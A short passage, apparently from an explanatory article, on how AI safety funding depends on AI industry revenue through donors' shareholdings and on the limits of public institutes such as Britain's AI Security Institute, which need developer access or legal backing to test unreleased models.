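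Donations may also depend on AI revenue indirectly. Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026, several times the estimated cost of six months of computing for its safety research. Nobody has reported how much of that money will go to AI safety. If donors' wealth is in AI companies' shares, a fall in those companies' sales could reduce both donations and the companies' safety budgets at the same time.

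Public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, avoid that problem, though they depend on government budgets and on politicians staying interested. They can study risks to people who buy nothing from AI companies. But they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access or the law requires it to.
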